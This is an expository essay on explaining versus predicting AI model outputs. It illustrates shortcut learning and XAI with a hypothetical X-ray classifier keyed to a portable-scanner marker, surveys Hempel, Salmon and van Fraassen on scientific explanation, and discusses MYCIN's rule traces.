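# Explaining and predicting the outputs of AI models

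## What it means to explain an AI model's output, and to predict it

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as an X-ray or a typed question, into an output, such as a label or a written answer. Predicting an output means saying in advance what it will be. Explaining it means saying why the model gave that output rather than another. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and their work and the reaction to it shaped most later discussion of scientific explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. With models that learn from data, however, a person can predict outputs well without being able to explain them well.

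### The scanner example

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen chest X-rays for lung opacities, which are pale patches where fluid or inflamed tissue has replaced air, often because of pneumonia. The model either flags an image for a doctor or clears it. Half of the hospital's images show an opacity. Some images carry a small printed marker, which means that staff took them with a portable scanner. The marker is on 80% of the images with an opacity and 20% of those without one. The model flags every image that has the marker and clears the rest.

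A doctor who has worked with the model for a month might well conclude that it flags lung opacities. The table compares that belief with what the model does.

| What is on the image | Share of images | Model's output | Output expected by someone who believes "it flags lung opacities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity and marker | 40% | Flag | Flag (right) |
| Lung opacity only | 10% | Clear | Flag (wrong) |
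| Marker only | 10% | Flag | Clear (wrong) |
| Neither | 40% | Clear | Clear (right) |

The doctor's belief gives the right prediction for 80% of images, but the lung opacity does not affect the model's output. If someone retouched an image from the top row, the model would still flag it with the opacity removed, but not with the marker removed. The doctor's predictions are right only because the opacity and the marker usually occur together, and they are wrong for every image that has one without the other.

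The link between the two features is real, although the numbers are made up. *Superiority of Supervised Machine Learning on Reading Chest X-Rays* describes portable chest X-rays as central to intensive care, where clinicians use them to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. At one of the hospitals studied in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), most images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Images from its emergency department carried printed text showing that a portable scanner had been used. Zech and colleagues warned that a model could learn to treat a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia. Portable scans may also be linked to disease for reasons other than severity. According to *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest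 Imaging Database*, the team behind this UK image collection expected more portable scans among infected patients partly because staff could easily disinfect the machines and wheel them to dedicated wards.

### Three questions about one patient

Suppose a woman in intensive care has bacterial pneumonia, and her X-ray shows a lung opacity and carries the marker. One might want to know three things.

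- What will the model output? A flag. The doctor's mistaken belief and the true rule both give this answer.
- Why did the model flag her image? Because the marker is on it.
- Why is she ill? Because bacteria infected her lungs.

The marker explains the flag but not her illness. If anything, her illness explains why the marker is on her image, since she was too ill to move and staff brought the scanner to her bed.

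Explaining a model's output, such as why it flagged a patient's image, is different from explaining the world, such as why the patient is ill. People who write about explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for explaining models, often warn against confusing the two. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of a model that marks a patient as at risk of sepsis and an XAI tool that ranks low blood pressure as the leading factor. The tool has only identified a feature that the model used, but a clinician will be tempted to conclude that sepsis has caused the patient's blood pressure to drop, which may be true.

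Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, regard this move from claims about the model to claims about the world as one of the field's basic confusions. They accept that a researcher could study models purely for their own sake. But they object that vendors and researchers present the methods to doctors and other professionals using terms such as "reasons" and "decision factors", which suggest real causes.

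In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig contrast a narrow view of XAI, which aims to explain a model or its outputs, with a broad view that also covers what the model has found in the data. On the broad view, explaining a model can teach us about the world, but how well this works depends on what the model has learned. In the scanner example, we learn that sicker patients at this hospital tend to get portable scans. That is true, but it only describes how the hospital works and does not help anyone understand pneumonia.

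### How training can produce such a model

The scanner model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Engineers write the sorting rules of a conventional program themselves, but in machine learning they specify only how the program learns (Beisbart and Räz, 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*).

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure for training and testing a neural network. Engineers collect past cases with the right answers, here X-rays that a radiologist has labelled "opacity" or "no opacity". They choose a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A learning algorithm compares the network's answers with the labels and changes the weights in many small steps so that the average error falls. The engineers then test the network on cases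 they held back and accept it if it does well.

This procedure does not distinguish medically sensible features from other features that lower the error. At the scanner hospital, a network that guessed at random would be wrong on half the images, one that used only the marker would be wrong on 20%, and one that recognised every lung opacity would do better still. A real network would probably learn some of both features, but the marker is easier to learn because it looks much the same on every image, while opacities vary and can be faint. The example assumes that the model relies entirely on the marker, to keep the two features separate. Testing on the held-back cases does not reveal this reliance, because they come from the same hospital and carry the marker in the same proportions.

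Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that are predictive in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers and differences in image resolution among the features that medical models may pick up. Accuracy, the share of a model's outputs that are correct, cannot reveal the problem alone. The scanner model is right about the lungs in 80% of cases, and the doctor correctly predicts its output in exactly those cases.

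### Why a network can be opaque when every weight is known

Engineers can look inside an AI model, but this helps them explain its outputs less than one might expect. Philosophers call a model opaque when people cannot get the knowledge they need about how it arrives at its outputs. Such a model is often called a black box, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes as a model whose inputs and outputs we can see, without seeing why it produces those outputs.

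Sometimes the only obstacle is access, for instance when a company keeps its model secret. Other models are harder to explain because the difficulty remains even with full access. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and anyone with the file can read them all. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that such networks are fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but calls their logic "largely semantically unintelligible", meaning that people cannot, in general, translate the formula into statements about the thing the model deals with. In the scanner model, for example, no parameter is labelled "marker". Beisbart and Räz add that the calculation from input to output has too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time, and that scientists cannot easily match the activity inside the network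 to features they recognise in the data.

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the copy on any X-ray and say, correctly every time, whether the hospital's own model will flag it. This gives them the output in advance, though one may doubt whether it counts as prediction. They could do it for years without suspecting that the marker matters. Another person, who knows only that the model flags the marker, will also be right every time and can say why the model flagged any given image, but doesn't know how its seven million weights detect the marker. Boge and Mosig distinguish ignorance of how a model works from ignorance of what it has learned, and note that a person can have one without the other.

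Knowing the training method is not enough to explain a model's output. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the method itself is not mysterious, and that students in a first course often program it themselves. Stein and Raidl would agree, but they argue that the course of any particular training run is hard to understand, because the result can depend on the starting weights and the particular data. The training method for the scanner model is the same whether the network ends up responding to lungs or to markers.

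Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish between what is obscure to developers, to experts in the subject and to lay users. Looking at the data can matter as much as skill with neural networks. Zech and colleagues, for example, noticed the distinctive text on the portable scans only after going through images by hand.

### Why-questions and the answers people give to them

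Someone who asks a why-question, such as "Why did the model flag this image?", takes for granted that the event happened. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, calls what is taken for granted the topic of the question. The questioner usually also has alternatives in mind, and van Fraassen calls the topic and these alternatives together the contrast class. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells a well-known example in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that banks are where the money is. His reply is a good answer to why he robbed banks rather than other places, but a poor answer to why he robbed at all.

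Miller applies the idea to a program that classifies pictures of animals and correctly labels a crow. If the user asks why the program chose "crow" and not "magpie", pointing to the beak, wings and feet does not help, since a magpie has those too. The answer has to cite a difference between the two birds, such as the magpie's white colouring.

If a doctor asks why the scanner model flagged an image rather than clearing it, the answer is that the image carries the marker. If the doctor asks why the model flagged a patient's image today but cleared last month's, the answer is that only today's image carries the marker. Explaining why the model responds to markers rather than lung opacities requires a different sort of answer, about the training data. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) holds that explanations are always contrastive, meaning that every why-question has an alternative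 behind it. It also reports an opposing view that people ask some why-questions simply out of curiosity about how a fact came about, with no alternative in mind.

Since people cannot read the answers off the weights, they often use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Some methods score each input feature for its share in the output (feature attribution). Others fit a simpler model that gives roughly the same outputs as the original. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these simpler models to Newtonian physics, which engineers rely on every day but breaks down at very large and very small scales. They think such approximations are valuable for teaching professionals to predict what a system will do, but misleading when presented as explanations to people who do not know where they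 stop working.

"It flags lung opacities" is an approximation of this kind. It matches the scanner model's outputs 80% of the time, but it has no faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the outputs.

### One output, general behaviour, and the decision that follows

In an explanation, the explanandum is what someone wants explained, and the explanans is what is offered to explain it. In an example from *Unifying VXAI* (2025), the explanandum is a network's classification of one image, and the explanans is a heatmap that highlights the important parts of the image.

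Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that people who ask for explanations of AI may want to know how the model behaved in a particular case or how it functions in general. XAI researchers call these local and global explanations. The global explanation of the scanner model is that it flags all and only the images with the marker. Every local explanation follows from this, such as that the model flagged this image because the marker is there. Real networks rarely have such a simple global explanation. An account that is accurate for one patient's image may be wrong for the next, and a collection of local explanations does not provide knowledge of the whole model.

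Justifying a decision is a separate task. CHAI notes that clinicians may have to act partly on a model's output while remaining legally responsible for a wrong decision, so they have good reason to ask what the output is based on. Patients have an interest too. The first version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, and Beisbart and Räz argue that people who want such an explanation are looking for justification, meaning the reasons that support the decision, more than a scientific account of how the output arose.

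Suppose the hospital treats a man for pneumonia because the model flagged his image, which has a marker but no lung opacity. The marker fully explains why the model flagged the image, but it doesn't justify treating him.

The flag is still some evidence of a lung opacity. The model flags half of all images, and 80% of those show an opacity, compared with 50% of images overall, so someone who knew nothing else about a patient would be right to take a flag seriously. But the doctor on the ward knows that her patient had a portable scan, and once she also knows how the model works, she can see that the flag adds no further evidence. Here the explanation of the model matters to the decision because it shows her how much weight to give the output.

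Duede thinks that a good track record lends a model's outputs some support, but usually less than most scientific disciplines require. He argues that the model's opacity does the most harm when people treat an output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it, and much less when the output only suggests where to look. He cites mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots from others. Its success gave them reason to search for a mathematical connection, but a proof of that connection would not depend on how the network worked. A doctor can use the scanner model in a similar way, by taking a flag as a prompt to read the X-ray herself and deciding on treatment from what she finds. She would still have to read the cleared images as well, since one in five of the lung opacities is on an image without a marker.

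## 1948 to 1980: explanation and prediction as one logical form, and the counterexamples

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury briefly drops before it rises. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) opens with this example. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury, which sinks. Then the mercury warms up, and because it expands much more than glass does, the column rises. Someone who knew what the thermometer was made of, and how glass and mercury respond to heat, could have predicted both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that any argument that soundly explains an event could also have predicted it.

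### The deductive-nomological model

Philosophers of science call a general pattern of explanation a "model", a sense unrelated to AI models. In the pattern that Hempel and Oppenheim proposed, an explanation is an argument. Its conclusion, the explanandum (E), describes the event. Its premises, the explanans, state particular conditions (C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ), such as that the tube is glass and the water is hot, and general laws (L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ), such as the law of how mercury expands. Hempel later called this the deductive-nomological (D-N) model, where "nomological" means that it relies on laws. A sound explanation has to meet four conditions.

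- E follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- Every statement in the explanans is true.

Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to be true. They considered requiring only strong evidence, but then an explanation that scientists accepted on good evidence and later gave up would have been correct at first and incorrect later. They found it more natural to say that it was never correct, although people once had good reason to believe it.

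In the scanner example, the flag on a patient's image has a D-N explanation. The model flags every image with the marker, and this image has the marker, so the model flags it. "The model flags every image with a lung opacity" cannot replace that law because it is false, since the model clears one in five of those images.

A law also has to be more than a true generalisation. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), contrasts the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the statement that all members of a certain school board are bald. The law implies that the oxygen in a cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it, but the statement about the board does not imply that a man would be bald if he joined. By this test the scanner rule is like a law, since the model would have flagged a cleared image if the image had carried the marker. Salmon, in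 *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of the debate, notes that laws were also not supposed to refer to particular objects. The scanner rule concerns a single program, but we can restate it to cover any program with the same weights.

The philosopher Michael Scriven denied that explanations need laws. In his example, you knock a table with your knee, and a bottle of ink tips over and ruins the carpet. He argued that "You knocked over the ink" is a complete explanation, and that a caveman could give it with as much certainty as a physicist. Hempel replied that anyone who gives this explanation assumes that such knocks generally have such effects. Without that assumption, they would only be saying that one thing happened after another. He added that the caveman might be relying on a false generalisation, since he would probably expect spilled mercury to stain the carpet too.

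Hempel's reply is convincing, but it shows only that some law lies behind the explanation, and perhaps nobody can state that law. Hempel compared such explanations to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. They become more useful as someone fills in the conditions and laws.

### The inductive-statistical model

Many scientific laws give only probabilities, so an event may not follow from them with certainty. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished a deductive and an inductive mode of both explanation and prediction, and he revised his account of the inductive one in 1965. His main example is a man called John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Penicillin cures most of these infections but not all of them. The explanation has two premises and a conclusion that they make probable:

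- The probability of recovery, given a streptococcus infection and penicillin, is r, where r is close to 1.
- Jones had a streptococcus infection and took penicillin.
- So, with probability r, Jones recovers.

This is the inductive-statistical (I-S) model. Hempel did not say how close to 1 the probability has to be, because he thought any minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary.

A new premise can reverse the probabilistic argument in an I-S explanation, but it can never invalidate the valid deduction in a D-N explanation. If Jones's infection was of a strain that resists penicillin, his recovery was very unlikely. In another of Hempel's examples, the weather at Stanford is warm and sunny on 27 November. One could explain this by pointing out that 95% of November days there are warm and sunny. But suppose the day before was cold and rainy, and only 20% of days after such a day are warm and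 sunny. Then one could have explained cold weather on the 27th just as well. Hempel found it disturbing that one could have an explanation ready whatever the weather.

Using all the available evidence would not solve this, because people who ask why something happened already know that it happened, so on all their evidence its probability is 1. Hempel therefore proposed a weaker rule, the requirement of maximal specificity. If an explanation places a case in some class, and we know that the case also belongs to a narrower class within it, the outcome must have the same probability in both classes. (The rule makes an exception for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone, such as the probability of recovery among patients who recovered.) If we know that Jones had the resistant strain, we can no longer explain his recovery by citing penicillin's general success rate.

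Suppose a doctor at the scanner hospital knows nothing about the marker. She explains a flag by saying that the image shows a lung opacity and that the model flags 80% of such images. If 80% is high enough, this is an acceptable I-S explanation, given what she knows. It stops being acceptable when she learns that the model flags every image with the marker and that this image has it, because the probability of a flag is then 100% rather than 80%.

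Hempel accepted this kind of result. He held that a statistical explanation of a particular event is always relative to what people know at the time, whereas a D-N explanation can be true whether or not anyone knows it. This is hard to accept in the doctor's case, because the opacity had no effect on the model's output even before she learned about the marker. It seems better to say that her explanation was wrong all along.

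### One argument, before or after the event

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction differ only in the circumstances in which people use them. We explain an event when we know it has happened and then find the laws and conditions from which it follows. We predict it when we derive it from those laws and conditions before it happens. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" fails this test because many cars stay upright after a blowout, and the explanation leaves out what was different about this one.

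Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis, or the thesis of structural identity. In 1965 Hempel divided it into two claims:

- Every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, if people had known its premises in time.
- Every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

Hempel still defended the claim that explanations could have served as predictions. This is almost trivial for D-N explanations, whose premises entail the event. He also argued, in a way that covers statistical explanations, that an acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" has to show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. Otherwise we would have no grounds for saying that the answer explains it. He considered it an open question whether predictions could serve as explanations.

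### Explanations that could not have served as predictions

Paresis, a disease of the nervous system, develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Scriven argued that a patient's syphilis therefore explains his paresis. But according to Salmon, only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the right prediction for any one of them is that he will not. If Scriven is right, this explanation could not have served as a prediction.

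Hempel answered that a necessary condition of an event does not, in general, explain it. Only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why a man won first prize. This example is persuasive if we want to know why he won rather than another ticket holder, but less so if we want to know why he won rather than a neighbour who never bought a ticket. Similarly, syphilis helps explain why a patient has paresis when a healthy man does not, but not why he has it when another syphilitic does not. Hempel's reply assumes that an explanation must make the event likely, which Scriven denied.

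Hempel illustrated a further reply with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes cancer in some people but not in most. Suppose that those who get it are unusually sensitive to radiation, and that nobody has a test for this sensitivity. Once a person has developed cancer after exposure, we can infer that he was sensitive. The exposure and the sensitivity together then explain the cancer, and they would have let us predict it if we had known about the sensitivity beforehand. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the event itself is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of the premises. One could treat paresis in the same way, by supposing that some syphilitics have an unknown susceptibility. But if it is a matter of chance which patients develop paresis, there is no such susceptibility to find, and no extra premise would have made the prediction possible.

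In another of Scriven's cases, engineers may conclude that metal fatigue brought down a bridge because they have ruled out overloading and outside damage and found signs of fatigue. But they know that the fatigue was bad enough to cause a collapse only because the bridge collapsed. Hempel replied that he was making only a conditional claim, that someone who had known how bad the fatigue was could have predicted the collapse. For a fuller treatment of Scriven's arguments, he referred readers to Adolf Grünbaum, who defended the symmetry thesis in 1963. Grünbaum argued that Scriven had confused how we know that an event occurred with whether it follows from the explanans. We often have records of past events and never of future ones, but the thesis concerns only the logical connection between the premises and the event.

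Evolution raises a similar difficulty. Stephen Toulmin pointed out that scientists accept Darwin's theory as a powerful explanation of the origin of species, although nobody has used it to predict a new one. Hempel thought that people overestimate how much the theory explains. The history of life shows that the dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but it does not explain why. To explain their extinction, we would also need detailed hypotheses about their environment and competitors, and these would have given us grounds for at least a probabilistic prediction.

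Salmon argues that the dispute depends on how widely the thesis applies. If it covers only D-N explanations, there can be no counterexample to the claim that explanations could have served as predictions, because the conclusion of a valid argument always follows from its premises. He finds the paresis case "quite telling" against the thesis if it also covers statistical explanations. Salmon seems right. The D-N version is safe because Hempel built prediction into the definition of "explanation", and the examples suggest that scientists and doctors do not always use the word that way.

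### Predictions that do not explain

Koplik spots are small whitish spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever and the other later symptoms. Hempel conceded that we would not say the patient developed a fever because of the spots, but he did not regard the case as decisive. He suggested that injecting a little measles virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the full disease. If so, "Koplik spots are always followed by measles" is not a law, and the prediction never had the form of a D-N explanation.

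Hempel left the question open because of a different kind of prediction, which Scriven and Israel Scheffler had raised. If someone has tossed a coin many times, the results are a good basis for predicting the percentage of heads in the next thousand tosses, but they do not explain the later results. Theorists disagreed about how probabilistic inference works, and so about whether such predictions use any laws. According to Rudolf Carnap's theory, one can infer from observed cases to new ones by logic alone. According to other theories, one can do so only by assuming that the cases come from a random process with certain statistical features. That assumption is itself a general law, so the prediction might be an incomplete explanation after all. Hempel thought the question could not be settled until this disagreement was.

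Salmon gives a simpler case. You try several figs from a tree, find them all tasteless, and warn a friend that the next one will be tasteless too. Salmon thinks this prediction is perfectly reasonable but doesn't rely on any law.

The barometer is harder for Hempel to answer, because Salmon's version assumes a law. Suppose a storm always follows a sharp drop in the reading on a properly working barometer. We can then deduce the storm from the drop, and the deduction meets the requirements of the D-N model. But the drop in the reading does not explain the storm, since a fall in air pressure causes both. Similarly, sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but they knew of no causal connection between the moon and the tides, and Salmon says they had no explanation.

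One could respond as Hempel did to the Koplik spots, by denying that there is a strict law about barometers and storms. Someone could lower the air pressure around a barometer in a sealed box, and the reading would fall without causing a storm. But this shows that the barometer does not explain the storm only because it shows that changing the reading does not affect the weather. The D-N model has no condition about what happens when we change one thing and leave another alone.

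### The flagpole and the pendulum

Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example shows that even a deduction from a genuine law can fail to explain its conclusion. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow on level ground from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this is a good explanation of the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the same law. Both arguments meet the conditions of the D-N model, but few people would say that the shadow explains the pole's height.

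Salmon argues that "prediction" in the symmetry thesis has to mean any inference from the known to the unknown, because Hempel did not require the conditions in the explanans to come before the event. On this reading, the flagpole example involves a prediction even though the pole is already standing, so it counts against the claim that predictions could serve as explanations.

Hempel discussed a pendulum example with the same structure. The period of a simple pendulum, the time it takes to complete a swing, is t = 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g is the acceleration of free fall. A pendulum 100 centimetres long has a period of about two seconds. We readily say that the length explains the period, but not the reverse. Hempel considered the suggestion that this is because we can change the length at will and thereby control the period. He rejected it because we can also change the period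 at will, by changing the length. He concluded that common sense offers no clear way to decide whether deducing the period from the length or the length from the period is an explanation.

His own wording suggests otherwise. We can change a pendulum's period by changing its length, but we can't change its length by first changing its period. James Woodward later built a theory of explanation on differences of this kind.

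Bromberger tried to solve the problem without appealing to causes. He thought that we ask why something is so when it departs from a general rule, and that the answer should cite whatever accounts for the departure. For example, the rule that no pendulum has a period of two seconds is false, but we can correct it by adding "unless it is 100 centimetres long". The length is therefore a correct answer to why a pendulum has that period. The reverse rule, that no pendulum is 100 centimetres long unless it is swinging with a period of two seconds, is false because a pendulum of that length may be hanging still. So the period is not a correct answer to why a pendulum has that length. Salmon thought Bromberger had noticed something important, that an explanation has to cite what makes a difference to the event. But he also reports that Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the solution fails even for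 the cases it was meant for.

### Irrelevant premises

An explanation can also satisfy the D-N model while citing something that makes no difference. In one example Salmon discusses, someone casts a "dissolving spell" on table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, because all salt does, so we can deduce that this sample will dissolve. In another, John Jones takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. No man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, so this too follows from a true generalisation.

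Both arguments would have made reliable predictions but explain nothing, so they also count against the claim that predictions could serve as explanations. Salmon, however, treats them mainly as a problem of relevance. He says that several technical devices would keep them out of the D-N model, but that the problem is more serious for statistical explanation. Suppose most colds clear up within two weeks whether or not people take vitamin C. One could then "explain" a patient's recovery by saying that she took vitamin C and that most people who take it recover within two weeks. This meets the I-S model's requirement of high probability, even though the vitamin made no difference.

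The same problem arises in the scanner example. The model flags every image that has both the marker and a lung opacity, and a patient's image has both, so the model flags it. The generalisation is true, and the deduction is valid and needs it, but the opacity is irrelevant to the flag, just as the spell is irrelevant to whether the salt dissolves.

### Salmon's statistical-relevance model

In 1971 Salmon proposed the statistical-relevance (SR) model, in which an explanation depends on whether factors change the probability of the event, not on whether that probability is high. To explain why a member of some class has a certain property, one divides the class into groups with different probabilities of the property, until no further factor would make a difference within any group. The explanation consists of the probability in each group and the group to which the individual belongs. It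 is not an argument, and it does not have to show that the event was to be expected.

Salmon's relevance criterion deals with several of the counterexamples. Untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to about 25%, so it is relevant even though most people with it never develop paresis. The spell is irrelevant because salt is just as likely to dissolve without it, and the pills are irrelevant because men who do not take them are no more likely to become pregnant. By dropping the requirement of high probability, Salmon also gave up the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.

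The barometer needs an extra step, because its reading does change the probability of a storm. But once we know that the air pressure has fallen, the reading adds nothing. Salmon called this screening off. A factor C screens off a factor D from an event B when the probability of B given both C and D is the same as its probability given C alone, but different from its probability given D alone:

P(B | C and D) = P(B | C) ≠ P(B | D)

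In the scanner example, the marker screens off the lung opacity from the flag.

| Images | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|
| All images | 0.5 |
| Images with a lung opacity | 0.8 |
| Images with the marker | 1 |
| Images with both | 1 |

An opacity raises the probability of a flag from 0.5 to 0.8, but it is irrelevant once the images are divided by the marker. The probability is 1 for images with the marker and 0 for images without it, whether or not there is an opacity. The marker, however, remains relevant among images with an opacity, where it raises the probability from 0.8 to 1. So the SR explanation of a flag divides the images by the marker and leaves out the opacity. On this account, the doctor who explained the flag by the opacity was wrong, whether or not she knows about the marker.

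### Why probabilities do not give the direction of explanation

Statistical relevance is symmetric, so if the marker makes a flag more probable, a flag makes the marker more probable. Half of the images carry the marker, 80% of those with an opacity do, and all of the flagged ones do, whether or not they show an opacity. So the flag screens off the opacity from the marker, with the same numbers as before. Staff print the marker before the model receives the image, so flagging an image cannot put the marker there. Yet if the SR model were all there is to explanation, we could explain why an image carries the marker by saying that it was flagged.

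Screening off also cannot show whether a factor is an indirect cause. At the scanner hospital, staff choose the portable scanner for patients who are too ill to move. Imagine a second hospital where staff look at an earlier X-ray and use the portable scanner for 80% of patients with an opacity and 20% of the others. If the opacities persist until the next scan, all the probabilities are the same as at the first hospital, and the marker screens off the opacity at both. But at the second hospital the opacity is part of the reason for the flag, because it led staff to use the portable scanner. Data on opacities, markers and flags alone could not distinguish the two hospitals. That would require knowing how staff choose the scanner, or doing an experiment. Salmon came to think that statistical relevance was only evidence for an explanation, and he turned to a theory based on causal processes.

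### Van Fraassen and the role of context

In 1980 van Fraassen offered a different response to the flagpole counterexample. He argued that the direction of an explanation comes only from the interests of the person asking. Every why-question, he said, has a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation, which is the kind of connection the questioner wants between the answer and the topic. Someone who asks why a patient died may want to know about the disease, the doctor's mistake or the delay in calling an ambulance. The context fixes the contrast class and the relevance relation, so the same words can express different questions on different occasions.

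On this theory, an answer to "Why P rather than the alternatives?" has the form "P rather than the alternatives, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, the alternatives are false, A is true, and A stands in the relevance relation to P and its alternatives. We judge the answer by how probable A is, how far A favours P over the alternatives, and whether some other answer does better, for instance by screening A off.

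Van Fraassen illustrated this with a story in which the length of a shadow may explain the height of a tower. A guest at a French country house complains that the tower's long shadow falls across the terrace. The host says that he built it 175 feet high in honour of Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 years old that year. Later a housemaid tells the guest that the host built the tower where he had killed a servant he loved, and made it tall enough that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love.

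Many readers have not accepted that the story reverses the usual direction of explanation. The host's wish for a shadow of a certain length explains the tower's height, and he had that wish before the tower existed. The shadow came afterwards and had no effect on the height. So one can accept everything in the housemaid's account and still hold that causes explain their effects, not the other way round.

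Philip Kitcher and Salmon raised a more general objection in 1987. Van Fraassen's theory places no limits on the relevance relation, so for any two true statements one can invent a relation that lets one explain the other. Kitcher and Salmon imagined someone who asks why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did and wants an answer in terms of the positions of the stars at his birth. The theory would count such an answer as an explanation if the context made astrology relevant. Van Fraassen could reply that in a scientific explanation the relevance relation has to come from accepted science. But then we need to know which relations science should accept, which is what Hempel and Salmon had been trying to work out.

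Context threatens the older theories less if it only settles which question someone is asking. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory is thoroughly pragmatic only if context still plays a role after it has been made explicit. A contrast class is easy to make explicit, and once a doctor has said that she means "flagged rather than cleared", the right answer is the same whoever is asking. The threat is greater if context can also decide what counts as relevant. A doctor who wants an answer in terms of what radiologists look for would then be right to say that the model flagged the image because of the opacity, although the opacity has no effect on the output.

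## 1972 to 1992: medical expert systems that showed their rules but not the reasons for them

An expert system is a program that applies knowledge its builders collected from specialists, usually as if-then rules. It does not learn from data, and people can read every rule it uses. One of the best known was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began developing in 1972. It advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. MYCIN could show a doctor the rules behind its advice, but it contained very little information about why those rules were medically sound.

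### How MYCIN reached its advice and explained it

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues in the book *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, describes how the program worked. A typical rule is that if an organism is round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

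MYCIN used such rules by backward chaining, which means working from a goal back to the facts it needs:

1. The program starts with a goal, such as identifying the organism.
2. It looks up the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal.
3. If it does not yet know whether a rule's conditions hold, finding out becomes a new goal. It pursues this goal with further rules or by asking the doctor.
4. It combines the conclusions of all the rules that apply.

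In a sample consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays a message that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is trying to use. It has already established that the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to the next goal and shows that it needs the category to identify the organism. The HOW command moves in the other direction and shows where an earlier finding came from. MYCIN cites another rule for the finding about oxygen, and shows that the doctor entered the Gram-negative result.

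This kind of explanation, a rule trace, is faithful because it comes from the rules that produced the advice. Swartout (1983) notes in *XPLAIN* that an explanation translated directly from a program's code is bound to be consistent with that code. A doctor with the full set of rules and the patient's data could also predict MYCIN's advice by working through the rules by hand, given enough time.

A complete trace comes close to a D-N explanation of the output, with MYCIN's rules as the laws and the patient's data as the conditions. This is true even though the medical conclusions are uncertain, because MYCIN will always infer *Neisseria* from the two test results with a certainty factor of 0.8.

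### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975. That April, he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he wrote an essay asking why the rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children was so difficult to understand. He later tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and found that the rules alone taught them too little.

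Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the rule's age limit as 8 and sets out the reasoning behind it:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in the growing bones → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → don't give tetracycline

MYCIN contained only the first and last steps of this chain. The steps in between are the same for every child, so the program could give the right advice without them.

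Suppose a doctor asks why MYCIN did not recommend tetracycline for a six-year-old. The answer "because the patient is under 8" correctly explains the output and lets the doctor predict that MYCIN will withhold the drug from other children under 8. But it does not explain what tetracycline does to a child, or justify the advice. A justification would need the causal steps by which tetracycline permanently blackens children's teeth, and a judgement that this harm is bad enough to rule out the drug.

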